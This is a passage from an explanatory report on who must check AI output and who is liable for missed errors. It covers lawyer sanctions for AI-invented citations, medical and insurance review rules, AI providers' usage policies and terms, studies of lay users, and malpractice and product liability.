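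The court found all five in breach. It imposed no further sanction on the lawyer who had written the first drafts of some sections, and it sanctioned the other four in proportion to their roles.

In *Withers*, both sides filed invented citations. The two out-of-state lawyers had drafted the briefs with AI tools, and their local counsel had not reviewed the filings, which bore their electronic signatures. Quoting an earlier decision, the judge held that all four had breached a duty that "cannot be outsourced to technology or delegated to co-counsel". The drafters bore more of the responsibility. The judge did not believe one drafter's claim that she had not known AI could invent cases. Two months after the hearing on her conduct, she filed two more documents in a bankruptcy court, both citing nonexistent authorities.

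According to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken the rules of professional conduct but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third, who was local counsel, had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors.

In all three cases the lawyers who had not drafted the text were still in breach, and their roles affected only the penalty. The penalties are hard to predict. Local counsel in Kansas was sanctioned even though he also received the drafts late and had at least read them. Accepting responsibility may have helped the Delaware lawyer, but a late draft is not a reliable excuse.

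Supervisors can also be held responsible for work they did not check. In Kearney (2026), *Lifetime Well LLC v. IBSPOT.COM Inc*, a senior lawyer had not checked a junior's work and dismissed the junior after the fake citations were discovered. The judge still found the senior lawyer in breach, along with the local counsel who had simply signed. One of the two had to pay $4,000 to a legal charity, according to Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026). The other had to share his firm's new AI policy with a group of Philadelphia lawyers as a lesson.

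### How many such decisions there are

Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches at HEC Paris, maintains the most widely cited count of cases involving AI hallucinations in legal filings. It stood at 2,334 worldwide on 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most of these cases involve people representing themselves (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). In Canada, they account for 81 percent of cases, according to Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026).

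Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* database covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but unconfirmed. It omits errors that nobody noticed and errors that judges handled without writing about them, so its total is a minimum.

The numbers fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes this largely to better AI models, and does not regard hallucinated citations as a major problem because there are so few cases. Tom Macintosh Zheng, a Toronto lawyer who keeps a Canadian database, told Law Times that current systems produce false citations that look more realistic, and also cite real cases that are irrelevant to the argument. Both could be right, since part of the decline may reflect a shift from invented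 cases to misdescribed ones, which courts are less likely to notice.

### Judges' own orders

Judges have signed documents with such errors too. In a Georgia divorce case, *Shahid v. Esaam*, a trial judge signed an order that the husband's lawyer had drafted, as is common there. The order relied on two fictitious cases. In June 2025 the state's Court of Appeals set it aside and fined the lawyer $2,500.

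The following month two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings after lawyers pointed out serious mistakes. In letters that Senator Chuck Grassley published in October 2025, Neals wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT without permission, and Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to help with drafting. In both cases the draft went onto the public docket before the usual review.

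Rule 11 does not apply to judges. The parties can ask for a correction or appeal, but they have to find the error themselves, in a document they would normally expect its author to have checked. Interim guidance for the federal courts, also from July 2025, tells judges and staff to review and independently verify AI output and cautions against delegating core judicial functions to AI.

### What clinicians must check

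Medical regulators apply the same principle in less detail. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, issued guidance in April 2024 that holds physicians responsible for using AI in care. A doctor who follows an AI recommendation should be prepared to explain why. In the UK, the General Medical Council also holds doctors responsible for decisions they make with AI.

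Medicare instructs clinicians who use a scribe, including an AI one, to sign the entry to authenticate the document and the care it describes. NHS England's 2025 guidance on AI scribes requires users to review the output before anyone acts on it. A Texas statute in force since September 2025 requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis or treatment recommendations to review all records created with it, following standards set by the state medical board, and to tell patients about the AI.

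California's AB 3030 makes review optional, but clinics that send patients clinical messages written by generative AI must include a disclaimer unless a licensed provider has read and reviewed the message. The state's privacy rules also let a business avoid a duty by having a person review first.

Clinicians often have less evidence for checking a note than lawyers have for checking a citation. A lawyer can open the cited case, but if an AI scribe has deleted the recording of a consultation, the doctor can compare the note only with memory and perhaps some test results. A doctor who signs twenty notes at the end of a clinic has to remember which patient mentioned a migraine prescription.

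### Can the clinician see the basis for a recommendation?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. Under a 2016 statute, software that advises health professionals is not a device if it meets four conditions:

- it does not analyse medical images or signals, such as scans or heart traces;
- it displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines;
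- it supports or provides recommendations to a health professional;
- it enables the professional to review the basis for the recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on it when deciding about a patient.

The radiologist's image-marking system therefore fails, even with a clear explanation of its results. For software that reads records or text, the fourth condition is usually the hardest to meet. The FDA's guidance, reissued in January 2026, recommends that developers state the intended users and patients, describe in plain language how the algorithm works, and summarise the data and clinical studies behind it. It also recommends that the software show the patient information it used and warn of anything missing. When a decision is urgent, the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the software's output, so the software is less likely to meet the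 condition.

The FDA's 2022 guidance treated software as a device if it gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options. Under the January 2026 version, the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

The test depends on the software's design and intended use, much as Article 14 of the EU's AI Act concerns what an overseer is able to do. The software does not become a device just because a clinician never opens the explanation. The exemption therefore relies on a review that the FDA does not observe. The FDA also does not examine exempt software before it is sold, so the doctor may be the first person outside the company to check whether the advice is sound.

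### Insurance denials

Some laws reserve a particular decision for a licensed professional. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, covers health insurers that use AI to judge whether treatment is medically necessary. The software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may decide that question. That person must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The software may not base a determination solely on data about groups of patients.

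Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to personally review any denial based on medical necessity and exercise independent medical judgment, without relying solely on another source's recommendation. Texas bars insurers' reviewers from using automated systems to make such denials, even in part.

An earlier dispute shows why requiring only a doctor's signature was not enough. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software compared the claims with lists of accepted diagnoses, and the doctors signed the rejections of mismatched claims in batches. Cigna replied that the process was a simple way of checking claims after treatment and did not deny anyone care. SB 1120 requires the reviewer to consider a patient's history and circumstances,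 which a doctor could not do in 1.2 seconds.

The ban on decisions by software covers denials, delays and modifications, and does not mention approvals. It protects patients from the error most likely to hurt them directly, but gives nobody a reason to look for treatment that the software wrongly approved.

### Accountants and consultants

The international code of ethics for accountants has had rules on technology since December 2024. Accountants who intend to use the output of technology must determine whether it is appropriate for the purpose. Among other things, they must consider the quality of the inputs and whether they understand the technology well enough to explain it. Auditors must also document their work so that an experienced auditor with no connection to the engagement could follow it.

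A well-known failure occurred in consulting. In 2025 Deloitte Australia gave the Australian government's employment department a report on the automated system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. The contract was worth about A$440,000. Chris Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited academic works that did not exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed the use of a generative AI model, and repaid the final instalment of its fee. The department maintained that the findings and recommendations stood.

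KPMG, like Deloitte one of the four largest accounting firms, later published a major report on AI that was found to be full of hallucinations (Hale, 2026). The code binds only members of the professional bodies, and many consultants at these firms are not members. Even in audit, where the rules are strictest, the UK's Financial Reporting Council found in 2025 that the largest firms did not formally measure how their automated tools affected audit quality.

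### How much checking is enough?

The duty to check is clearest for legal citations. Every authority must exist, and a lawyer who checks 29 out of 30 is in breach if the last one is invented. Florida amended its court rules in 2026 to require verification that authorities in filings "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library. In one case, a Delaware judge went further and required a sworn certificate naming the AI tool and the passages it had drafted, according to a tracker kept by the law firm Ropes & Gray. Both requirements leave the method of checking to the lawyer.

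Elsewhere the standard is a word such as "reasonable" or "appropriate". Formal Opinion 512 comes closest to describing an amount of work. A lawyer who uses a tool to summarise a large set of contracts need not read them all, provided they have tested the tool on a smaller subset and found its summaries accurate. The opinion does not give the size of the subset, and a small one can miss a high error rate. A tool that gets 9.5 percent of its summaries wrong would have about a 1 in 20 chance of making no mistakes in a test of 30 contracts, because $0.905^{30} \approx 0.05$. In a set of 1,000 contracts, it would produce about 95 wrong summaries.

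The rules are even less specific about time. California sets deadlines for an insurer's decision but no minimum time for the physician's review. A review of 1.2 seconds is plainly too short, but the statute does not settle whether two minutes would be enough for a patient with a 300-page record.

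## What is expected of people who use AI analysis for their own decisions?

A patient who asks a chatbot about chest pain is both the reviewer and the person who suffers if the answer is wrong. Laws on automated decisions bind organisations, and professional rules bind people who act for others, so in general no statute requires the patient to check the answer. People do take on a duty when they sign something. The US federal rule on court filings also covers people who represent themselves, and American taxpayers sign their returns under penalty of perjury, even if another person or an AI tool prepared them.

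Many people use AI to inform their own decisions. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll by KFF, a US health research organisation, in which 32 percent of American adults had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41 percent said a major reason was to look things up before deciding whether to see a provider. *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey in which 45 percent of participants said they were likely to use language models for legal questions. The share ranged from 25 percent for civil disputes to 58 percent for tenancy law.

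### Anthropic's rule on qualified reviewers

A new usage policy from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took effect on 12 November 2026. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires a qualified person to "meaningfully review" a high-risk recommendation before anyone gives it as advice to an individual who might rely on it, or uses it to implement a decision. The reviewer must have the authority to change the recommendation, the training or experience to evaluate the output in that field, and a licence if the law requires one for the activity. The reviewer remains responsible for the accuracy of the result. The user must also tell the individual concerned that AI was involved.

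The rule covers 11 areas. In law, medicine and finance it mostly concerns advice, such as what to do in a specific legal dispute, whether to change a dose, or which fund to buy. The other eight concern decisions about people: credit, insurance, housing, employment, education and credentials, access to health care, public benefits, and legal status and adjudication.

The exemptions include:

- general information that the model does not apply to the individual's circumstances;
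- wellness content, for example on sleep or exercise;
- help in understanding a diagnosis, advice or a decision that a qualified person has already given;
- internal drafting, research or analysis that is not the recommendation finally delivered;
- carrying out a decision that a person has already made.

Where the law permits, some decisions entirely in the person's favour, such as paying an insurance claim or granting a public benefit, also need no prior review. A partial approval does not qualify. Like California's law on insurers, the policy focuses on wrongful refusals.

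It is less clear whether the rule binds someone who asks Claude about their own illness. The policy applies to "anyone who submits inputs", including individuals who use Anthropic's apps, and has no express exemption for personal use. But the review must happen before the advice reaches the individual, and someone who asks Claude a question sees the answer immediately. Telling that person that AI was involved would also be pointless. The rule works only if someone else, such as an app developer or an adviser, passes the model's output to the individual. On that reading, a start-up that gives patients Claude's diagnoses needs a qualified person to review each one, but a patient who asks Claude directly does not. Some doubt remains, because a patient who is about to stop taking a medicine on Claude's recommendation is arguably using Claude to implement a decision.

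The policy's history supports the narrower reading. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) applied the requirement to "integrations" of its products and made "your business" responsible for the accuracy of what consumers received. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) then limited the requirements to consumer-facing output, excluding dealings between businesses. The current text makes the qualified person responsible instead of the business. It also replaces seven broad categories with the 11 areas and drops automated journalism from the list, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*.

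If Anthropic suspects a violation, it can warn the user or limit, suspend or end their access. The policy provides no remedy for the person who received the bad advice.

### How OpenAI's wording changed

An early OpenAI policy, which survives in an unofficial copy titled *Usage policies*, banned offering tailored legal or financial advice "without a qualified person reviewing the information". It also banned telling people whether they had a certain health condition. By October 2025, OpenAI's *Usage policies* instead banned the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional.

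That wording left it unclear whether a tenant could ask ChatGPT about their own lease. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* presented the wording as a restriction on how people could use the service. *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, from the law firm Baker Donelson, advised that people could still ask for legal, medical and financial advice, and that the tools would work as before.

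OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, largely remove the ambiguity. They ban building or offering "AI tools that provide others with tailored advice" that requires a licence, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. The ban does not cover a tenant asking about their own lease, because the tenant is not offering a tool to others.

A separate clause bans automating high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review, and this one could apply to an individual. It covers "submissions" and "transactions" that materially affect a person's rights, in areas including migration, medicine, law and credit. Someone who lets an AI agent file their visa application without reading it first would arguably breach the clause. But the reviewer does not have to be qualified, so the applicant could comply by reading the application themselves, even if they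 don't understand immigration law.

| Use | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| A person asks about their own symptoms | Probably no review required, but no express exemption | No professional required |
| An app recommends treatments to its customers | A qualified person reviews each recommendation first | A licensed professional must be appropriately involved |
| An employer uses AI to reject job applicants | A qualified person reviews first, and applicants learn that AI was involved | A person must review, with no stated qualification |
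| An insurer uses AI to approve and pay a claim in full | No prior review required, where the law permits | A person must review, with no exemption for favourable decisions |

### Terms that leave the checking to the customer

AI providers' contracts include usage policies that restrict what customers may do with the output, as well as terms that settle who bears the risk that it is wrong. OpenAI's *Business Terms*, which are written for companies and developers, make the customer "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs" and require the customer to evaluate their accuracy and suitability, using human review "as appropriate". OpenAI does not promise that the output will be accurate.

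The terms also exclude liability for indirect losses, such as lost profits, and cap each side's total liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Both limits have exceptions, including gross negligence. A firm paying $200 a month could normally claim no more than $2,400, even if a wrong answer cost it more. If a third party sues OpenAI over the customer's own application, the customer must cover OpenAI's costs. These terms are undated, and OpenAI's *Terms & policies* now lists a services agreement for business customers, so the current wording may differ.

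Individuals accept separate terms of use. Baker Donelson sees the 2025 changes as an attempt to limit liability by telling users that the output may be incorrect and does not replace professional advice. Bloomberg Government says OpenAI, Google and Anthropic protect themselves by shifting liability to users. Brenda Leong, who directs the AI division of the law firm ZwillGen, told it that people have some responsibility to understand that the machine is "definitely not your lawyer, your doctor, or your financial adviser".

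The clauses are partly reasonable, since nobody can supervise every private conversation, but they leave the checking to people who are poorly equipped to do it. A patient can't test an AI system on past cases before relying on it, as a hospital can, and a general warning doesn't tell the patient which sentence is wrong. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a study of AI self-diagnosis, points out that lay users have no training in interpreting symptoms, weighing competing diagnoses or judging how reliable an output is in their own case. They therefore depend more on the system's suggestions and are less able to detect bad advice.

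Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT-Drafted Legal Filings Could Drown Unprepared Companies* argues that the professions are treated unfairly, because lawyers face malpractice claims, court sanctions and disbarment while AI companies give similar help without equivalent responsibility. The insurer Nippon is suing OpenAI for $10.3 million in damages and an order barring OpenAI from practising law.

### When the public asks about symptoms

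People who use a language model can fail to reach a correct answer that the model gives when tested alone. In a trial led from Oxford, Bean and colleagues gave medical scenarios to 1,298 members of the public. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) reports that the models working alone named the right condition 94.9 percent of the time, while people who had those models to help them did so less than 34.5 percent of the time. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) reports that the trial was randomised and preregistered, and that it used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+.

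The right answer could have been lost in what participants typed, what the model replied or what participants concluded from the reply, so the difference between those figures does not measure how often people accepted wrong output. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* emphasises the first stage. Test cases already contain the relevant facts, whereas in a clinic someone has to gather them by taking a history. In an older study of 80 new outpatients, the diagnosis that doctors reached from the referral letter and history alone matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* argues that the models had the knowledge to ask the right questions but had not been trained with the objective of asking them.

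Checking an AI's reply is harder for a lay person than it looks, because every sentence may be true of the symptoms they described and the conclusion may still be wrong because they left one out. Current models are much stronger than the three in the trial and may ask better questions, but a high score on prepared cases would not show that they do.

Deciding how urgently someone needs care is a separate task. *CARE-Bench* cites a 2026 test of ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool, on written cases. The tool understated the urgency of 51.6 percent of clear emergencies and overstated it in 64.8 percent of non-urgent cases suitable for care at home. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues in reply that the format of such a test contributes to the failures. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often the tool errs in ordinary conversations.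 But because the tool erred in both directions, a user can't correct for its errors by always being more cautious than it advises, or always less.

### Legal advice from a model and from a lawyer

Schneiders and colleagues ran three experiments with UK residents, using 18 questions about traffic, planning and property law. Lawyers and the model GPT-4o had each answered every question. In the first experiment, 100 people each read nine answers from either source and rated how confident they would feel acting on the advice, from 1 to 9. Half the participants knew who had written each answer.

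Participants who did not know the source gave the model's advice an average of 7.23 and the lawyers' 6.74. A second experiment, with 78 new participants who also didn't know the source, found a smaller difference, 7.08 against 6.82. In the third, 110 people did better than chance at guessing whether a lawyer or a model had written each answer. The preference for AI advice therefore doesn't depend on people being unable to tell the two apart. It may come from the wording, since the participants had little else to judge by.

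Participants who knew the source rated the model and the lawyers about equally, at 7.42 and 7.30. The label may have removed the preference for AI, although the statistical evidence for this was weak, but it did not make people wary of the AI advice. This is discouraging for rules that rely on disclosure, including Anthropic's. However, Schneiders and colleagues cite a study in which 1,183 participants ranked a human doctor first, a doctor assisted by AI second and an AI system last.

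The experiments measured confidence but did not test what people would do or whether they preferred correct advice. One example shows why that matters. A questioner wanted to build a metal fence but said the council had refused permission and insisted on plain timber. The model cited planning legislation and advised complying with the council. The lawyer said that a fence within the height limits needs no planning permission, and that the rules do not restrict its colour or material unless the property is listed or in a protected area. Someone who followed the model's advice might have given up a fence they were entitled to build.

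### When can a lay person check the answer?

People can check facts about themselves better than anyone else can. The London patient from the first chapter knew he did not have diabetes, and a taxpayer can see whether a draft return includes income they never received. A lay person can also check a claim against an official source that states the answer directly, as with a filing deadline, a tax allowance or the maximum dose on a medicine's leaflet.

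In another traffic question, someone's father got a ticket under section 5(1)(a) of what the questioner called the "Road Traffic Offenses law". The model repeated the garbled name and described the offence as causing an obstruction. The lawyer presumed that the ticket meant section 5 of the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, which concerns breaches of orders restricting traffic on particular roads. The family could have found the discrepancy without legal training by rereading the ticket and looking up the section in the official text of the Act.

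Reading the source is not enough when the answer depends on an exception or a fact whose importance the reader doesn't recognise. A tenant asked a model about a landlord who had promised that a dog was fine and then invoked a "no pets" clause. The model's answer was that the spoken promise could have changed the contract. The lawyer said this would be hard to argue, and harder still if the lease allowed changes only in writing, because the Supreme Court has held such clauses binding. The tenant could check the lease for such a clause in a few minutes, but someone would first have to tell them to look for it.

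People who use AI analysis for their own decisions can check it by asking a professional. They have most reason to do so before a step that is hard to reverse, such as stopping a prescribed medicine, signing a settlement or moving retirement savings. This need not be expensive, since a pharmacist can check a dose and a housing charity can often read a lease. In a possible emergency, checking could delay help, so someone with crushing chest pain should call an ambulance even if a chatbot has said it is probably indigestion.

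## Who answers when a reviewer misses an error?

When a reviewer misses an error and someone is hurt, a professional regulator can discipline the reviewer. The injured person can also seek compensation from the reviewer, from the organisation that employs them, or from the provider of the AI system. Each of these actions has its own test, so one can succeed even if another fails.

In a hypothetical case, a hospital's AI system drafts a report on a patient's chest scan that lists no suspicious findings, although the scan shows a small tumour. The radiologist, a hospital employee, looks through the images quickly, agrees with the draft and signs it. A year later the patient learns that the tumour has spread.

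### The radiologist and the hospital

A medical regulator would ask whether the radiologist is fit to practise. It can restrict or end a doctor's career, but it does not compensate the patient. It can also act when no patient was injured. A radiologist who signed reports without opening the images could face discipline even if every report was correct. One honest miss in a careful career would rarely justify discipline.

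Negligence law concerns this one scan. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* that patients in both the United States and Germany must generally prove that the doctor owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the injury. The doctor clearly owed a duty here, but causation might be in doubt. In the English case *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor's negligence delayed a man's cancer treatment and cut his chance of surviving ten years without the disease from 42 to 25 percent. The House of Lords rejected his claim because he would probably not have survived that long even with prompt treatment. Some American states do compensate patients for a lost chance.

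The hospital can be liable in two ways. Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for an employee's negligence even if the employer did nothing wrong. *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) stresses that this still requires a finding that the employee was at fault. The hospital also owes patients its own duty, which it might breach by failing to train staff on the system or by setting a pace that leaves no time to look at the images.

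Hospitals already face large claims over misread scans. *Maine jury awards $23.1 million in medical malpractice case* (Iversen, 2026) describes a June 2026 verdict that found a hospital and its parent organisation negligent. The patient was left permanently paralysed after delays in diagnosing and treating pressure on his spinal cord. The article mentions no AI system, but a patient harmed by an AI-assisted misreading could sue the same kinds of defendant.

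### The provider

A claimant in a product liability case does not have to show that anyone was careless, but does have to show that the product was defective. Lawton and colleagues explain that this is difficult in England because software supplied without hardware does not appear to count as a product under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, and because proving a defect in an opaque system takes costly expertise.

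The EU's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) will soon make such claims easier. It counts software as a product and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Member states have until 9 December to write it into national law. Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania had done so by August, and eight other countries had published bills, according to Inside Privacy, a blog of the law firm Covington.

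If the new rules governed the invented case, the patient would have to show that the system did not provide the safety a person is entitled to expect. One missed tumour would not prove that, because no detection system finds them all. But the court must consider all the circumstances, including whether a product meant to prevent damage failed to do so. The patient's claim would be much stronger if the system missed tumours of this size far more often than its instructions stated.

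The directive also helps claimants who cannot examine how the software works. Once the patient has shown that the claim is plausible, the provider must disclose relevant evidence. If the provider does not, the court presumes that the software was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the software broke mandatory safety rules intended to prevent this kind of harm. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The provider may rebut any of these presumptions.

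Under Article 13, the radiologist's mistake does not reduce what the provider owes the patient. Contract terms cannot reduce it either, so a liability cap like the one in OpenAI's business terms would not bind an injured patient. Human review could still help the provider's defence, because courts consider instructions for use when deciding whether a product is defective. A provider might argue that a system sold with an instruction to check every image was as safe as anyone could expect. The patient could reply that the court must also consider reasonably foreseeable use, and that hurried review is foreseeable.

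People who use AI for their own decisions have less protection, because an injured person's own fault can reduce or cancel the provider's liability. The directive covers only death and injury, damage to property, and loss of data, with exceptions for professional property and data. It would not compensate someone for a wrongly refused loan or a lost job. According to its recitals, information is not a product, so the provider of a general chatbot could argue that a false sentence is not a defect.

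The European Commission proposed separate AI liability rules in 2022 but withdrew the proposal in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new rules in October 2026, while the centre-right considered the AI Act sufficient.

American courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies over a teenager's suicide, but only those about the app's design, not the ideas it expressed. The parties settled before trial. In many states, the manufacturer of a medical product meets its duty to warn patients by adequately warning their doctor. A warning to check the output can therefore protect the software's provider and become evidence against the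 radiologist. According to the health-care publication AJMC (2026), the law professor Brian Sheppard believes that software companies have little legal exposure and that practitioners are left with the liability.

### What would a careful doctor have done?

The claims against the radiologist, and against the hospital as employer, depend on whether the radiologist took reasonable care. In the United States, a jury usually decides after hearing from experts hired by each side. German courts routinely appoint independent experts, whose opinions are often decisive. In England, a doctor is generally not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports what the doctor did and that opinion withstands logical analysis.

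Under all three approaches, the radiologist is judged against what a competent radiologist would have done with that scan and that tool, so neither following nor rejecting the AI system is decisive. Signing without opening the images would almost certainly be a breach. If the radiologist did look, the experts would argue about whether a competent colleague would have seen the tumour, which looks more obvious once they know where it is. The hospital's protocol, the system's instructions, the time stamps and the system's findings could all be evidence. *Radiologist burnout* notes that some institutions store those findings permanently with the images.

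The radiologist might argue that relying on the system was like relying on a colleague. In *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority*, the English Court of Appeal held inexperienced doctors to the standard of their post, but accepted that they could meet it by seeking a senior colleague's help. The comparison is weak, because the radiologist can question a senior colleague, and that colleague is accountable for the advice.

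Tacconelli and colleagues say there are not yet enough real negligence cases involving medical AI to study. The best evidence on how juries might treat them comes from experiments.

### The risk of disagreeing with the AI system

A clinician can be blamed for following wrong advice without checking it or for rejecting correct advice. In a June 2025 study in *NEJM AI*, Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested whether people judge these mistakes differently. They gave 1,334 US adults a short description of a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. For each condition, the descriptions differed only in the role AI played. Participants then decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care.

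| Share siding with the patient | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | 56% | 65% |
| The AI system also missed the abnormality | 50% | 64% |
| The AI system found it and the radiologist disagreed | 73% | 79% |

A radiologist who missed something that the AI system also missed fared about as well on liability as one who missed it without AI. Radiologists who overruled a correct AI warning fared considerably worse. Bernstein therefore said that missing what AI found could be worse for a radiologist than a miss without AI, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025).

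Other participants also learned the system's error rate. In the brain-bleed case, learning how often its warnings were false cut the share siding with the patient from 73 to 49 percent. The effect was much smaller in the lung cancer case. A defence lawyer would therefore want the jury to hear the false-alarm rate, which gives hospitals a reason to measure it.

The same group published a follow-up in *Nature Health* in March 2026. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI system had flagged. The radiologist read the scan only after seeing the warning in one version, and both before and after seeing it in the other. Nearly 75 percent found a breach when the radiologist read the scan once, compared with 53 percent when the radiologist read it twice,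 although the wrong conclusion and the patient's brain damage were the same in both versions. AJMC notes that nobody knows whether a second reading would also reduce liability when the AI system misses the abnormality, as in the invented case.

Treatment decisions show a related pattern. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor whose patient was harmed after the doctor accepted or rejected an AI system's advice to give standard or nonstandard care. Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 and added German participants. They analysed answers from 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors, who rated on a scale from 1 to 7 whether other careful doctors could have made the same decision about a chemotherapy dose.

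When the AI system recommended the standard dose, Americans rated accepting the advice at 5.45 and rejecting it at 4.74. German doctors, asked to imagine themselves as court experts, gave ratings of 6.03 and 5.31. But a doctor who rejected this advice also gave a nonstandard dose, and raters may have objected to the rejection, the dose or both. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose separates these two reasons. Americans rated the standard dose at 5.45 when the system had recommended it and 5.03 when the doctor had overruled the system to give it. For the nonstandard dose, the ratings were 5.16 and 4.74. For both doses, ratings were about 0.4 points higher when the system had recommended the dose.

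Legal scholars had worried that malpractice law would deter doctors from following unusual AI advice, even if it was good. These results suggest otherwise, since participants rated accepting and rejecting nonstandard advice about equally. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, November 2026) also reported research that found doctors who disagree with AI are more likely to lose a malpractice suit.

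Participants in these experiments read a few paragraphs and answered alone, without the lawyers, live experts or jury discussion of a real trial. They also always knew that the patient had been harmed. The results therefore concern blame after an injury, while a doctor's overall risk also depends on how often following the advice prevents one. Grayson Baird, a co-author of the radiology studies, argues that the fear of blame already discourages radiologists from disagreeing with AI. The resulting false alarms cause patients anxiety and lead to unnecessary tests.

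### Moral crumple zones and liability sinks

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the title phrase for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had limited control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas this person protects the reputation of the technology.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators thought too much water was flowing, so they shut off pumps that should have cooled the reactor. The control room did not directly show the level of cooling water in a critical tank, and managers had ignored a recurring fault in the filters. Newspapers nevertheless blamed human error. Elish argues that focusing on the operators' mistakes hid the part played by designers, managers and regulators.

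Manufacturers sometimes share the blame with operators or take all of it. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave patients massive overdoses while its display indicated to technicians that it had delivered no dose. By the time the accidents became widely known, investigators had traced them to the software, and the manufacturer took the blame. After a driver using Tesla's Autopilot reached for a dropped phone and caused a fatal crash, a Florida jury in August 2025 held the driver 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. It ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, mostly in punitive damages.

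Elish writes about public blame, and Lawton and colleagues make a similar argument about legal liability. They compare the clinician to a heat sink, which draws heat away from a machine. Suing the clinician takes less evidence than suing the software company, and the clinician's employer can pay. The clinician can in principle seek a contribution from the company, but the contract may exclude it.

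Keeping a clinician in the process can also benefit the AI tool's developer. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging* suggests that the developer is liable for errors when an autonomous tool is used correctly, but the clinician is liable for errors made with an assistive one. Lawton and colleagues add that a developer can bring a system to market more quickly and cheaply by presenting it as decision support. A developer could therefore want a reviewer's signature even if the reviewer catches few errors.

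When a clinician is sued, the employer normally pays the damages, but *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* argues that the lawsuit can still harm the clinician personally and professionally. It also points out that regulators can remove bad clinicians from practice, but that no comparable mechanism exists for software companies.

### Why keep a named person responsible?

There are still good reasons to hold the reviewer responsible. A radiologist who faces no consequences for signing a report has less reason to open the images. The injured patient also benefits from having an identifiable person to turn to. Lawton and colleagues regard the low cost of suing the doctor as a problem for clinicians, but without it the patient might not be able to obtain compensation at all.

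This justifies naming a responsible person, but not making that person bear the whole loss. Liability can improve checking only for errors that reviewers can find. For other errors, reviewers can protect themselves only by refusing to use the system or by ordering more tests, while the provider has little incentive to fix the fault. Compensation also requires a defendant who can pay, and the hospital could pay without a finding against the radiologist.

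According to *Docs' AI angst* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026), the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organisation, called in November 2026 for laws protecting physicians from liability when they use an AI product as intended and it injures a patient. Under its proposal, hospitals, insurers and vendors would answer for harmful errors if they had required the product's use, and AI companies would have to carry adequate insurance.

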